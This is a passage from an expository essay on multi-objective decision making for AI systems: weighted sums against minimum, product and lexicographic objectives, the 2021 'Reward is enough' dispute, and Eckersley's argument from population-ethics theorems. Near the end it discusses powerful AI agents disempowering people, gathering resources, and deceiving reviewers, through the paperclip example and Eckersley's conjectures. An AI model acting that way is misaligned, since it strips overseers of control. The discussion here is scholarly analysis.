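| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 | 0 |
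| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

All three plans are undominated. Many people would choose plan C, because it is the only one that doesn't leave a district with nothing. But plan A scores at least 5 if w is at least 0.5, and plan B scores more than 5 if w is below 0.5. Plan C always scores 4, so no value of w gives it the highest score.

If C gave each district 6, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. At 4, it never wins because it lies below the straight line from A to B on a graph of the two benefits. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), a paper on scheduling drones, gives a short proof for any number of goals. The proof is that a weighted sum always reaches its maximum on the outer boundary of the shape formed by joining up the options, so an option inside that shape cannot win under any weights.

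The minimum and the product both select C. So does the sum of the square roots of the benefits, which is 3.2 for A and B and 4 for C. Each of these is a single objective function that gives every plan one number, so the example rules out fixed weights on the benefits but not single objectives in general. Layard and Oparina's survey had already moved away from fixed weights, since a one-point gain counted for less the happier the person was.

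A product can miss good options too. If the plans were instead (10, 1), (1, 10) and (3, 3), their products would be 10, 10 and 9, so the third plan would lose. It would still lose if one district's benefit were raised to some power before multiplying, but it would win if plans were ranked by their smaller benefit. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains this geometrically. Options with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, which can't touch a dent in the frontier of undominated options, while those with equal products lie on a curve, which reaches into some dents but not all. A Chebyshev score, which is based on the goal where an option falls furthest short of an ideal, can reach every undominated option.

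These functions are harder to use in training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes non-linear methods that should work in theory but failed in practice, in one case because the training signal became too noisy. However, *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in resource allocation, got its most robust results on heavily dented frontiers with a smoothed Chebyshev score.

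Someone who favours weights might suggest tossing a coin between A and B, which gives each district an expected benefit of 5, compared with 4 under C. This is a good answer if the city can alternate between the plans every week without losing any benefit, because both districts then get 5 and C is dominated. If the city must choose once, the result depends on whether it takes the minimum before or after averaging. The minimum of the two expected benefits is 5, but the expected minimum is 0, because one district gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a function of expected rewards can't capture features of the outcomes that depend on more than their average. A city that objects to leaving any district without ambulances should take the minimum before averaging.

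### Absolute priority

Some people give one goal absolute priority, meaning that no amount of anything else can make up for even the smallest loss of it. For example, an ambulance service might always choose the plan with the fewest deaths and consider cost only when two plans would lead to the same number of deaths. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

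This is a total order, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function assigning each option a real number can represent it when both quantities are continuous. Suppose there were such a function u(x, y), where x is the amount of the good with priority, y is the amount of the other good, and both can take any value from 0 to 1.

1. For every x, more of the second good is better, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). This leaves a gap between the two numbers.
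2. If x′ is greater than x, then u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1), because the first good has priority. The gaps for different values of x therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of x has a fraction of its own.
4. There are more values of x between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

The problem does not arise when deaths are counted in whole numbers. If every plan costs less than £1 billion, the service can count each death as £1 billion and add the cost. But planners usually compare risks, which are continuous, so one plan might have 2.0001 expected deaths and another 2.

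Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a machine for which one outcome is infinitely bad. They assume that any chance of this outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Building on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, they prove that representing these preferences takes two numbers. The first depends on the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and the second on the expected utility if the machine avoids it. The machine compares options on the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

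Exact ties between real risks are rare, so the second number would rarely matter. A hospital run this way would spend its whole budget to reduce the chance of a disaster from 1.0000001% to 1%. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that absolute priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Most people who say safety comes first probably want something weaker, such as a limit on risk.

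### A limit and a very large weight

A hard constraint rules out every option beyond a stated limit, and the remaining options are then compared on something else. The proportionality rule for attacks works like this. A very large weight, by contrast, keeps rewarding improvement after the system has met the limit and still allows a breach if the gain is big enough. If the penalty for an unsafe dose is £10 million, a system will choose an unsafe dose that saves £11 million.

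Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no weight reproduces the limit. Call its two quantities risk and cost, and suppose cost = √(1 − risk²), so that reducing risk always costs something. A developer wants the lowest cost with a risk of at most 0.5:

| Rule | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise cost, with risk at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Minimise cost + c × risk, with c below 1 | 1 | 0 |
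| Minimise cost + c × risk, with c above 1 | 0 | 1 |

As c passes 1, the result jumps from one extreme to the other. At exactly 1, the extremes tie, and both still beat the option the developer wants.

Weights can do the same job as a limit if the problem is convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two options is no more costly or risky than their average. But the developer still has to find the right weight, which took seven training runs in one test that required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters. Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a weight can relax the requirement just as much and look like routine tuning.

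Developers can approximate a limit more closely by penalizing only breaches. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically match the limit exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Under further conditions, some penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite weight.

The practical difference can also be small. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches for controlling a building. No controller could keep conditions within the comfort limits at every moment, so the hard version also relied on a large weight. Its results were similar to those of the soft version with a large weight, though it used 7% more energy with one control method and about 30% more with the other.

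Limits can also fail when no option meets them. During a flood, an ambulance service may have no plan that reaches everyone within eight minutes, but it still has to choose a plan. *The Weakest Link* (2026) shows that if the penalty for a breach is infinite and every option breaches the limit, every option scores minus infinity. The service then can't use the scores to tell a nine-minute plan from a 40-minute one.

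It also matters whether a limit applies to each action or to an average. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) draws this distinction between methods of controlling heating and cooling. With equal numbers of calls from a town and its surrounding villages, a service can meet an eight-minute average by reaching the town in four minutes and the villages in 12. Limits on averages can also make it best to act at random. If the only useful plan costs £10 million and expected spending can't exceed £5 million, the best permitted policy is to toss a coin and carry out the plan on heads. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that maximising a single reward never requires randomness, because at least one of the best policies always works without it.

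### The 2021 dispute over reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities associated with intelligence can be understood as ways of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to reduce its hunger needs perception to find good nuts, memory to find them again, and some social skill to mislead thieves.

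*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts learning from reward but argues that the reward should be a list of numbers, one for each goal, instead of a single number.

Silver and colleagues argued that one number can represent many goals, and gave weighted combinations as an example. Vamplew and colleagues replied that fixed weights miss some undominated options and that no single number can represent the absolute priority of one goal over another. Both points are correct, but the point about fixed weights doesn't rule out a single number, because that number could be a minimum or a product instead of a weighted sum.

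Silver and colleagues also treated learning with several objectives as a special case, and argued that a solution to the general problem would cover it. Vamplew and colleagues argued that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. That is true, but to decide what to do, an agent also needs a rule for comparing lists. If that rule ranks every pair consistently, a single number can usually represent the ranking. The main exception is a rule that gives one goal absolute priority over another.

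The third disagreement was about animals. Evolution selects for reproduction, but Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that an animal has many drives, such as hunger and thirst, whose relative importance changes with its condition. They concluded that these drives can't be reduced to one objective. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* answers that this doesn't follow, because a fixed function can combine the drives and take the animal's condition as an input. It says a better objection is that bodily variables have lethal limits, which makes a drive more like a requirement to satisfy than an amount to maximise.

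Finally, Silver and colleagues suggested that intelligence might emerge from almost any reward. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even found a company. Vamplew and colleagues compared this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. The two groups were partly answering different questions, since Silver's group asked what could produce intelligence and Vamplew's asked what would be safe to build. A list of rewards is safer than a single reward only if its designers include what matters.

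Vamplew and colleagues also made a practical proposal that doesn't depend on their mathematical objections. An agent would learn good policies for many trade-offs in advance. People would choose one and review the results, and if they disliked them, they could switch to another without retraining the agent. After a crash, the engineers of a driverless car could see how the car had traded travel time against the risk of harm. Vamplew and colleagues conceded that a superintelligent system might deceive the people reviewing it.

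### Rewards that arrive one step at a time

Later work has established much more precisely what a single reward can express. Most of it concerns Markov rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current situation and action.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One of their examples translates easily to ambulances. A crew works two shifts and must cover the north on one and the south on the other, in either order. Let n₁ and s₁ be the rewards for covering the north and south on the first shift, and n₂ and s₂ the rewards on the second. For both acceptable schedules to be equally good, we need:

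n₁ + s₂ = s₁ + n₂ = V

The unacceptable schedules earn n₁ + n₂ and s₁ + s₂. These also add up to 2V, so at least one of them must earn V or more. Whatever the rewards are, staying in one of the districts for both shifts earns at least as much as sharing the time.

The problem goes away if the reward for the second shift can depend on where the crew spent the first. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable Markov reward for a task in a known environment or shows that none exists.

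Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that a Markov reward can represent a goal exactly when the preferences behind it meet five conditions:

- Completeness: the preferences compare every pair of prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
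- Continuity: for any three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Absolute priority violates continuity. A limit on an expected total can violate both independence and continuity.

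Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider an agent with several rewards and a rule for combining their expected totals. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of every policy only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't reproduce rules that give one goal absolute priority, compare policies by their lowest total or set hard limits. The city can compare its three finished plans by their minimum, but a designer usually can't turn that minimum into points that an agent earns call by call, because the best next step may depend on which district has received less so far.

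They also prove that Markov rewards can't express the standard forms of risk aversion. Silver and colleagues had listed risk-averse utilities among the things a reward can represent, but the proof doesn't quite refute *Reward is enough*, because that paper allows the reward to depend on the whole history.

Despite the theorem, if a designer already knows which policy they want, and it involves no randomness or memory, some Markov reward will make it the best one. Skalse and Abate require the reward to capture the whole ranking of policies because agents rarely find the best one, so the order of the imperfect ones matters too. A designer can also keep the rewards separate and train the agent directly on a smooth function of their totals. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) develops learning methods for a broad class of such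 objectives that includes the weighted sum as a simple case.

Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as one of several possible languages for goals. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the rewards produce together. The paper cites work from 2025 that extends the language to goals such as keeping a running total within a range. An ambulance service could use such a goal for its fuel or its staff's hours.

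### Choosing a better function

Replacing fixed weights with a minimum or a product can stop a system from overlooking plan C, and adding a limit can stop it from trading away a safety requirement. But these functions can give different results, which also depend on how each function is specified.

Maximizing the minimum means choosing (4, 4) over (100, 3.9), which few people would do. The minimum is also the same for (4, 4) and (4, 9), although the second is better for the south and no worse for the north. The city could use the total to break such ties. It would also have to measure both districts' benefits on a common scale to tell which is smaller.

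The product doesn't need a common scale, because doubling every figure for one district doubles every plan's score. But it does depend on where the city puts zero. Suppose each district already gets a benefit of 10 from existing services, and the city scores the totals instead of the gains:

| Plan | North | South | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
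| C | 14 | 14 | 196 | 14 |

Under the product, C now loses, though none of the plans has changed.

No choice of function will fix a bad proxy, such as using emergency calls to measure need in a district where people have stopped calling because ambulances never come. Someone also has to set each limit, and a limit on risk can be as arbitrary as a weight.

A single number also ranks any two options as equal or one as better, even when people think neither is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals that leave some options incomparable. Switching from a sum to a minimum doesn't change that. It also doesn't settle what the city should do if the north wants to maximise the total and the south wants to maximise the minimum.

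## The impossibility theorems and the argument against objective functions

Replacing a weighted sum with a minimum or a product changes how a city ranks its ambulance plans, but the city still gets a single ranking. Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that decisions about people's lives shouldn't rest on a single ranking, whatever formula produces it. He presented the argument as a poster in 2017 and as a paper at the SafeAI workshop in 2019.

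The argument goes like this:

1. Weapons, criminal risk tools and systems that allocate scarce resources choose between outcomes in which different people live, or live better or worse lives.
2. Philosophers have proved that every total order over populations breaks at least one principle that most people find very hard to give up.
3. People don't agree on which principle to give up, so it would be irresponsible for a developer to build that choice into a system.
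4. Such systems should therefore not have a total order as their objective. Their objectives should be explicitly uncertain.

Eckersley applies the same reasoning to rigid, rule-based bureaucracies and says the theorems also affect the value of a statistical life and the QALY. The theorems are sound, but they concern choices between populations of different sizes, which bail tools and waiting lists rarely involve.

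### How philosophers rank populations

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its theories assign each life a level of welfare, which measures how well the whole life goes for the person living it. A life with positive welfare is worth living, and a life with zero welfare is neutral.

The simplest theory adds up everyone's welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that this favours a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller population of very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

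Maximizing average welfare avoids that result but leads to another. Suppose one person has a welfare of 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1. The average would be 34 with the two people and 49.5 with the one, so maximizing it means creating the person whose life is bad. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

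A third theory subtracts a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before summing, so that lives barely worth living count against a population. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Sadistic one. With a critical level of 10, adding ten people at 5 changes the total by −50 and adding one person at −10 changes it by −20, so under this theory it is better to add the person with the bad life.

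After showing that several more elaborate theories fail too, Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations based only on welfare must break at least one of six conditions. Eckersley relies on this theorem but slightly overstates it. Eckersley's list includes the Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, under which every equal population is worse than some unequal one of the same size with less welfare. Arrhenius proved only that a ranking might have to place at least one equal population below such an unequal one.

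### Four populations in a circle

Eckersley also uses a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's, which has four conditions:

- **Quality:** there is some population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse.
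- **Inequality aversion:** if enough people are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above theirs, even though the best-off people lose by it.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

These invented populations show how they conflict:

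| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| X | 1,000 people at 101 and 199,000 at 1 | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| Y | 200,000 people at 2 | 400,000 | 2 |
| Z | 200,000 people at 3 | 600,000 | 3 |

The proof follows a short version by Teruji Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*:

1. Let W be the happy population that the quality condition promises.
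2. X is at least as good as W, by dominance addition. The original 1,000 people are slightly better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living.
3. Y is at least as good as X, by inequality aversion. The 1,000 drop from 101 to 2, and 199,000 people rise from 1 to 2. (Anyone who thinks 199,000 is too few can choose a larger number, since the condition only requires that some number is enough.)
4. Z is better than Y, by egalitarian dominance, because all 200,000 people are better off.
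5. So Z is better than W, by transitivity. But quality requires W to be at least as good as Z, whose lives are barely worth living.

The word "better" in step 4 is essential. Eckersley's general definition of a cyclic theorem uses only "at least as good as" links. A ranking that treats all the populations as equally good satisfies every link in such a circle, so the circle isn't a contradiction. This gap doesn't affect Arrhenius's theorem, because egalitarian dominance rules that ranking out. But both of Eckersley's own results also need at least one "better than" link.

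Any three of the conditions can hold together for these populations. Four simple theories each break just one:

| Theory | Ranking, best first | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare | Z, Y, X, W | Quality |
| Average welfare | W, Z, Y, X | Dominance addition |
| Look only at the best-off person | X, W, Z, Y | Inequality aversion |
| Treat all populations as equally good | All tied | Egalitarian dominance |

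### Leaving pairs unranked

One of Eckersley's proposals is a partial order, which can leave two outcomes unranked. If a condition requires the system to rank a pair that it leaves unranked, he calls the condition "uncertainly satisfied" instead of violated.

Eckersley proved that a designer cannot leave just one link of the circle unranked and keep the rest. Suppose only W and Z are unranked and the other three links hold. Then Z is better than Y, which is at least as good as X, which is at least as good as W. By transitivity, Z is better than W, so the pair is ranked after all, in the order that quality rules out. The same happens with any other link, because the remaining three always connect its two ends. At least two links must therefore be unranked.

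More pairs than that are affected. If W is unranked against both X and Z, it must also be unranked against Y. Y cannot be at least as good as W, because then Z, which is better than Y, would be better than W. W cannot be at least as good as Y, because then it would also be at least as good as X, which is no better than Y.

A theory of roughly this kind already exists. Eckersley names John Broome's, in which the neutral level is vague, as a plausible example. In a simple version, the critical level could be anything from 0 to 10, and one population is better than another only if it has the higher score at every level in that range:

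| Population | Score if the level is 0 | Score if the level is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| X | 300,000 | −1,700,000 |
| Y | 400,000 | −1,600,000 |
| Z | 600,000 | −1,400,000 |

Z beats Y and Y beats X whether the level is 0 or 10, so the theory ranks those three. W comes last if the level is 0 and first if it is 10, so the theory does not rank it against any of the others.

Whether this escapes the theorem depends on the wording of the conditions. Thomas notes that Arrhenius usually states dominance addition as requiring only that the original population not be better than the enlarged one, and an unranked pair satisfies that version. If the quality condition likewise requires only that Z not be better than W, the theory with a range of critical levels meets all four conditions. But if quality requires W to be at least as good as Z, the theory violates it.

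Arrhenius concedes that his six-condition theorem requires a complete ranking, but doubts that giving up completeness is a satisfactory way to avoid its conclusion. If welfare is all that matters and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why a very happy population should be incomparable with one whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, had already proved a theorem that covers partial orders, using conditions that require one population to be at least as good as another. So a partial order can avoid wrong answers, but it can't give all the answers that Arrhenius thinks are right.

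### Giving each ranking a probability

Eckersley's other proposal is an uncertain ordering, which might give a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. He proved a limit on how far this can reduce the conflict. For a circle with n links, the argument comes down to this:

1. Every total order breaks at least one link.
2. The probabilities of breaking each link therefore add up to at least 1. (If an order breaks two links, its probability counts twice.)
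3. If all n probabilities were below 1/n, they would add up to less than 1, so at least one must be 1/n or more.

With four links, the chance of breaking at least one condition is at least 25%. The workshop version of Eckersley counts n + 1 links in the circle, so the same limit appears there as 1/(n + 1).

A designer can reach the limit exactly by giving each of the four simple theories a probability of 25%, but hardly anyone would give that much to the view that all populations are equally good. If the designer is certain of egalitarian dominance, the probabilities of breaking the other three conditions must add up to at least 100%, so at least one condition has a 33% chance or more of being broken.

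The system still has to turn these probabilities into a decision, and one common method brings back the single function that Eckersley wanted to avoid. In the expected choiceworthiness method, which Thomsen proposed for sentencing, the designer multiplies each theory's score by its probability and adds up the results. This gives every population one number and so produces a total order, which must break one of the conditions.

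It may also hand control to a theory that the designer thinks is almost certainly wrong. Suppose the designer gives average welfare a 99% chance of being the right measure and total welfare a 1% chance:

score of W = 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,099

score of Z = 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 600,000 ≈ 6,003

Z wins because totals are much bigger than averages. Multiplying the average by 1,000 would put W ahead, at 100,000 to about 8,970. But a population of five million people at level 3 would then score about 152,970, more than W. Eckersley makes this point about fixed exchange rates between total and average welfare, and cites Greaves and Ord (2017) for a similar result about moral uncertainty.

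Comparing the options two at a time doesn't work either. Suppose total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the best-off person each have a one in three chance of being the right measure. X is then probably better than W, Y is probably better than X, Z is certainly better than Y, and W is probably better than Z. A system that always switched to the option more likely to be better would cycle through all four forever. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as choosing at random among the options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a person when the probabilities are close.

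### Arrow's theorem

The same kind of circle can arise when people vote. If three doctors rank patients A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

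- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Eckersley sets this theorem aside because, he says, it results from two constraints that may not apply to AI systems. One is that we can't compare different people's preferences. The other is incentive compatibility, which means nobody can gain by misreporting what they want.

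He is right about the first. Arrow's method uses only each person's ranking of the options, and Arrhenius describes comparing welfare between people as the standard remedy. Arrhenius adds that anyone who adopts it then faces the population theorems, which assume such comparisons are possible.

Arrow's theorem holds even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, so it does not depend on incentive compatibility. Incentive compatibility is instead the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting rules that people can manipulate.

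Arrow's theorem applies even when the population is fixed, so it is closer to the everyday work of a hospital or a court than the theorems Eckersley relies on. A hospital would face Arrow's problem if it based its allocation rule only on its doctors' rankings of patients. It could avoid the problem by using a common scale to measure how much each patient would gain, if it trusted that scale.

### Decisions that don't change who exists

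Bail and triage decisions rarely change how many people will ever live. The contradiction in the four-population circle depends on such a change, with the number of people rising from 1,000 to 200,000. If every option contains the same number of people, dominance addition does not apply, and adding up welfare satisfies the other three conditions.

Eckersley's first step also covers decisions about who will "keep existing", which would include air strikes and liver transplants. But the theorems count whole lives. If a missile kills a woman of 30, her life still belongs to the population, with less welfare than it would otherwise have had. Her death changes the number of lives only if she would have gone on to have children. Whether to kill her is as serious an ethical question as any in this field, but the theorems don't address it.

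Some decisions do change who exists. Eckersley mentions fertility among the things a medical system may trade off, and a health service that pays for fertility treatment is partly deciding how many people will be born. *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2025) gives climate policy as an example of a public choice that affects population size. The argument would apply much better to an AI system that advised a government on such matters than to a bail tool.

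The same is true of the QALY, which NICE uses to decide which treatments to buy for patients who already exist. The Repugnant Conclusion would follow if an official instead used total QALYs to choose between a small, healthy population and a vast, sickly one.

Eckersley anticipated the objection that present systems make only small changes to the world. He replied that the stakes are lower but the same tensions already arise in bureaucracies and decision support tools. Small decisions can break principles we want a system to follow. Asking people for feedback helps, but they often miss important principles too, and a chain of their decisions can add up to harm. He was especially concerned about tools that users are too reluctant to question.

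These are good reasons to check what a tool does, but goals can conflict without making a consistent ranking impossible. Choosing among the three ambulance plans also involves a tradeoff between total benefit and help for the worst-off district, yet the city could rank the plans consistently in several ways. Eckersley gives no example of a bail or triage decision in which every consistent ranking violates a strong moral principle.

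### Giving up one of the conditions

For choices that do change the population, someone might still accept a total order by rejecting one of the conditions. Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, and several other philosophers also accept it. They can reject the quality condition and rank populations by total welfare.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) responds with a harder case, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one population has 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has 1,000 people at −100 and 300,000 at 1. Total welfare is 100,000 in the first and 200,000 in the second, so adding up welfare favours the second, in which 1,000 people suffer terribly. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this, perhaps because they think suffering matters more than happiness. Arrhenius proves that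 a theory which rules out results of this kind must violate one of four other conditions, none of which is dominance addition.

Leaving out dominance addition makes the theorem stronger, because many people doubt that condition. Parfit wrote that most people find it easy to believe that adding extra people makes things worse if their lives are only just worth living. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, agrees that dominance addition is the most doubtful condition in the simple version.

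Inequality aversion is also open to question. Thomas explains that it seems plausible partly because we can get from a very good life to a poor one in small steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. If some losses were of a different order from others, small gains for badly-off people would not have to make up for them, however many there were. A philosopher who thinks some losses are like this can give the best lives absolute priority over lives barely worth living, much as an ambulance service might give preventing deaths absolute priority over saving money.

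Eckersley doesn't deny that one of these positions could be right, but he thinks that with so much uncertainty and so little political agreement, adopting one explicitly "would, at present, be irresponsible". That is persuasive for a system that will shape the size of future populations, but less so for a liver score, because a function can give the wrong answer about 200,000 barely tolerable lives and still rank eight patients sensibly. Agencies also disagree over how to rank those patients, but mostly about how much priority the sickest should get, and the theorems don't bear on that.

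### Dropping the ranking altogether

Perhaps a system could do without judgements about which population is better, and follow rules about which choices are wrong. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows that the problem comes back. Suppose someone must choose between W, X, Y and Z, and each condition becomes a rule about choices:

1. Choosing Y is wrong, because Z has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
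2. If Y is wrong, X is wrong too, because Y is equal and has a higher average.
3. If X is wrong, W is wrong too, because X makes everyone in W better off and adds only lives worth living.
4. If W is wrong, Z is wrong too, because the people in W have excellent lives and those in Z have lives barely worth living.

Every option is now wrong. Arrhenius finds this unacceptable, since a person should at least be able to avoid doing wrong.

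This weakens the last step of Eckersley's argument. The conflict affects anyone who has to choose among the four populations, including a committee with no formula and a system with a partial order, so the theorems can't by themselves show that an uncertain objective is better than a certain one. The case for uncertainty has to rest on how the system behaves. Eckersley does argue that a system that draws from several well-supported options will sometimes break each principle but won't systematically sacrifice one goal to the others.

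Across thousands of similar cases, choosing violations at random may be fairer than always making the same group bear them. But for a single choice about the size of a future population, randomness seems a poor substitute for arguing about which violation to accept.

### Freedom, fairness and learned objectives

The theorems are about welfare, but Eckersley wants the conclusion to cover freedom, knowledge and fairness too. He says similar problems are "likely to arise" with almost any competing goals. He conjectures that there are more theorems about welfare only because economists and philosophers have been modelling it mathematically for over a century.

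His main evidence of the trend is the fairness results of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. These results show that one risk score can't have several statistical properties at once when base rates differ, but not that every ranking of outcomes breaks a moral principle. A court could still rank its options by, say, the number of people wrongly detained.

Competition between goals doesn't produce a circular ranking by itself either. Suppose we ask only that more freedom is better when welfare stays the same, and more welfare is better when freedom stays the same. Any weighted sum of the two with positive weights satisfies both conditions. An impossibility theorem would need stronger conditions about how much of one goal can make up for the other, and Eckersley doesn't supply any.

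Freedom could support his conclusion in another way. Arrhenius thinks that if liberty and welfare both matter and there is no way to weigh them against each other, some populations will be incomparable. But he adds that several values can matter and still be weighed. This argument therefore depends on whether liberty and welfare can be weighed, which no theorem settles.

Eckersley argues that developers can't avoid the problem just by having a system learn its objective from people's choices instead of writing one down. If the system ends up with a total order, he says, the theorems apply however it learned that order, and the conflict will show up in the supervisors' own answers.

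A common training method gives each option a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one option to the other. Suppose every supervisor prefers population X to W, Y to X, Z to Y and W to Z, and the developer asks these four questions equally often. Each population then wins one comparison and loses one, so the scores that fit best are all equal. The system therefore treats the four populations as equally good, which breaks egalitarian dominance, the one condition that hardly anybody disputes. The supervisors agreed on every answer, but no set of scores can represent all four answers.

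This reply is correct however capable the learning system is, but only if people's answers form a circle. If they don't, a single score can fit them, and learning may be a good way to find it. Eckersley also notes that methods based on the preferences of people alive today may give too little weight to people who don't exist yet.

### Moral certainty and disempowering others

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about much more powerful systems. Other researchers had argued that an AI with almost any specific goal might try to take power away from people, because people could use that power to interfere with the goal. Eckersley suspects that this danger is closely tied to moral certainty:

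- **Totalitarian convergence:** powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, and always want more of it, will almost always try to disable or disempower others.
- **Pluralistic non-convergence:** powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

He proves neither, and supports both mainly by comparison with politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed certainty about what is right.

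Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later model gives the first conjecture some indirect support. In it, a robot with a fixed, incomplete objective reduces everything the objective omits to the lowest possible level, which could include people's power to intervene. But the harm there comes from the omissions. If the objective included everything the person valued, the robot could be completely certain of it without working against them.

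The second conjecture is harder to accept. An agent that isn't sure which of ten goals is right may still find that money, computers and land would help with all ten. It could reasonably gather them while deciding, and anyone else who wanted the same resources would obstruct all ten goals. Eckersley's exception for people who threaten a wide range of objectives might then apply to almost everybody.

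## Deciding when options cannot be ranked

A system with a partial order still has to do something when it cannot rank two options. It can pick one, toss a coin or refer the decision to a person, and each of these treats the people affected differently. The right response depends partly on why the options are unranked.

### The completeness axiom

Utility theory usually rules out unranked pairs by assuming completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If a person's preferences violate this axiom, no single utility function can represent those preferences.

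*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of utility theory that doesn't assume any two options can be compared. Aumann thought this assumption, called completeness, was "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms. Like some of the others, it describes real people badly, but Aumann also found it hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose.

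The usual argument against completeness is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a housing officer has one flat and must choose between family A, which is in greater danger, and family B, which would gain more from the move.

1. The officer, who knows both families well, thinks that housing A is neither better nor worse than housing B.
2. The landlord then offers to repaint the flat if A moves in. Housing A with fresh paint is better than housing A without it.
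3. The officer still doesn't think that housing A is better than housing B. Paint doesn't settle a question like that.
4. If the two options had been exactly equally good, the paint would have tipped the balance. So they weren't equally good, and neither was better.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used a similar test in the 1980s, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of the argument about preferences back to the 1950s.

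A computer can represent such a gap with several utility functions instead of one. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, shows that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences under otherwise standard axioms. One option is then at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every function in the set.

Suppose that family A scores 10 for need and 4 for benefit, that family B scores 5 and 8, and that the officer would accept any weight on need from 0.3 to 0.6:

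| Weight on need | Family A | Family A with paint (benefit 4.1) | Family B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.80 | 5.87 | 7.10 |
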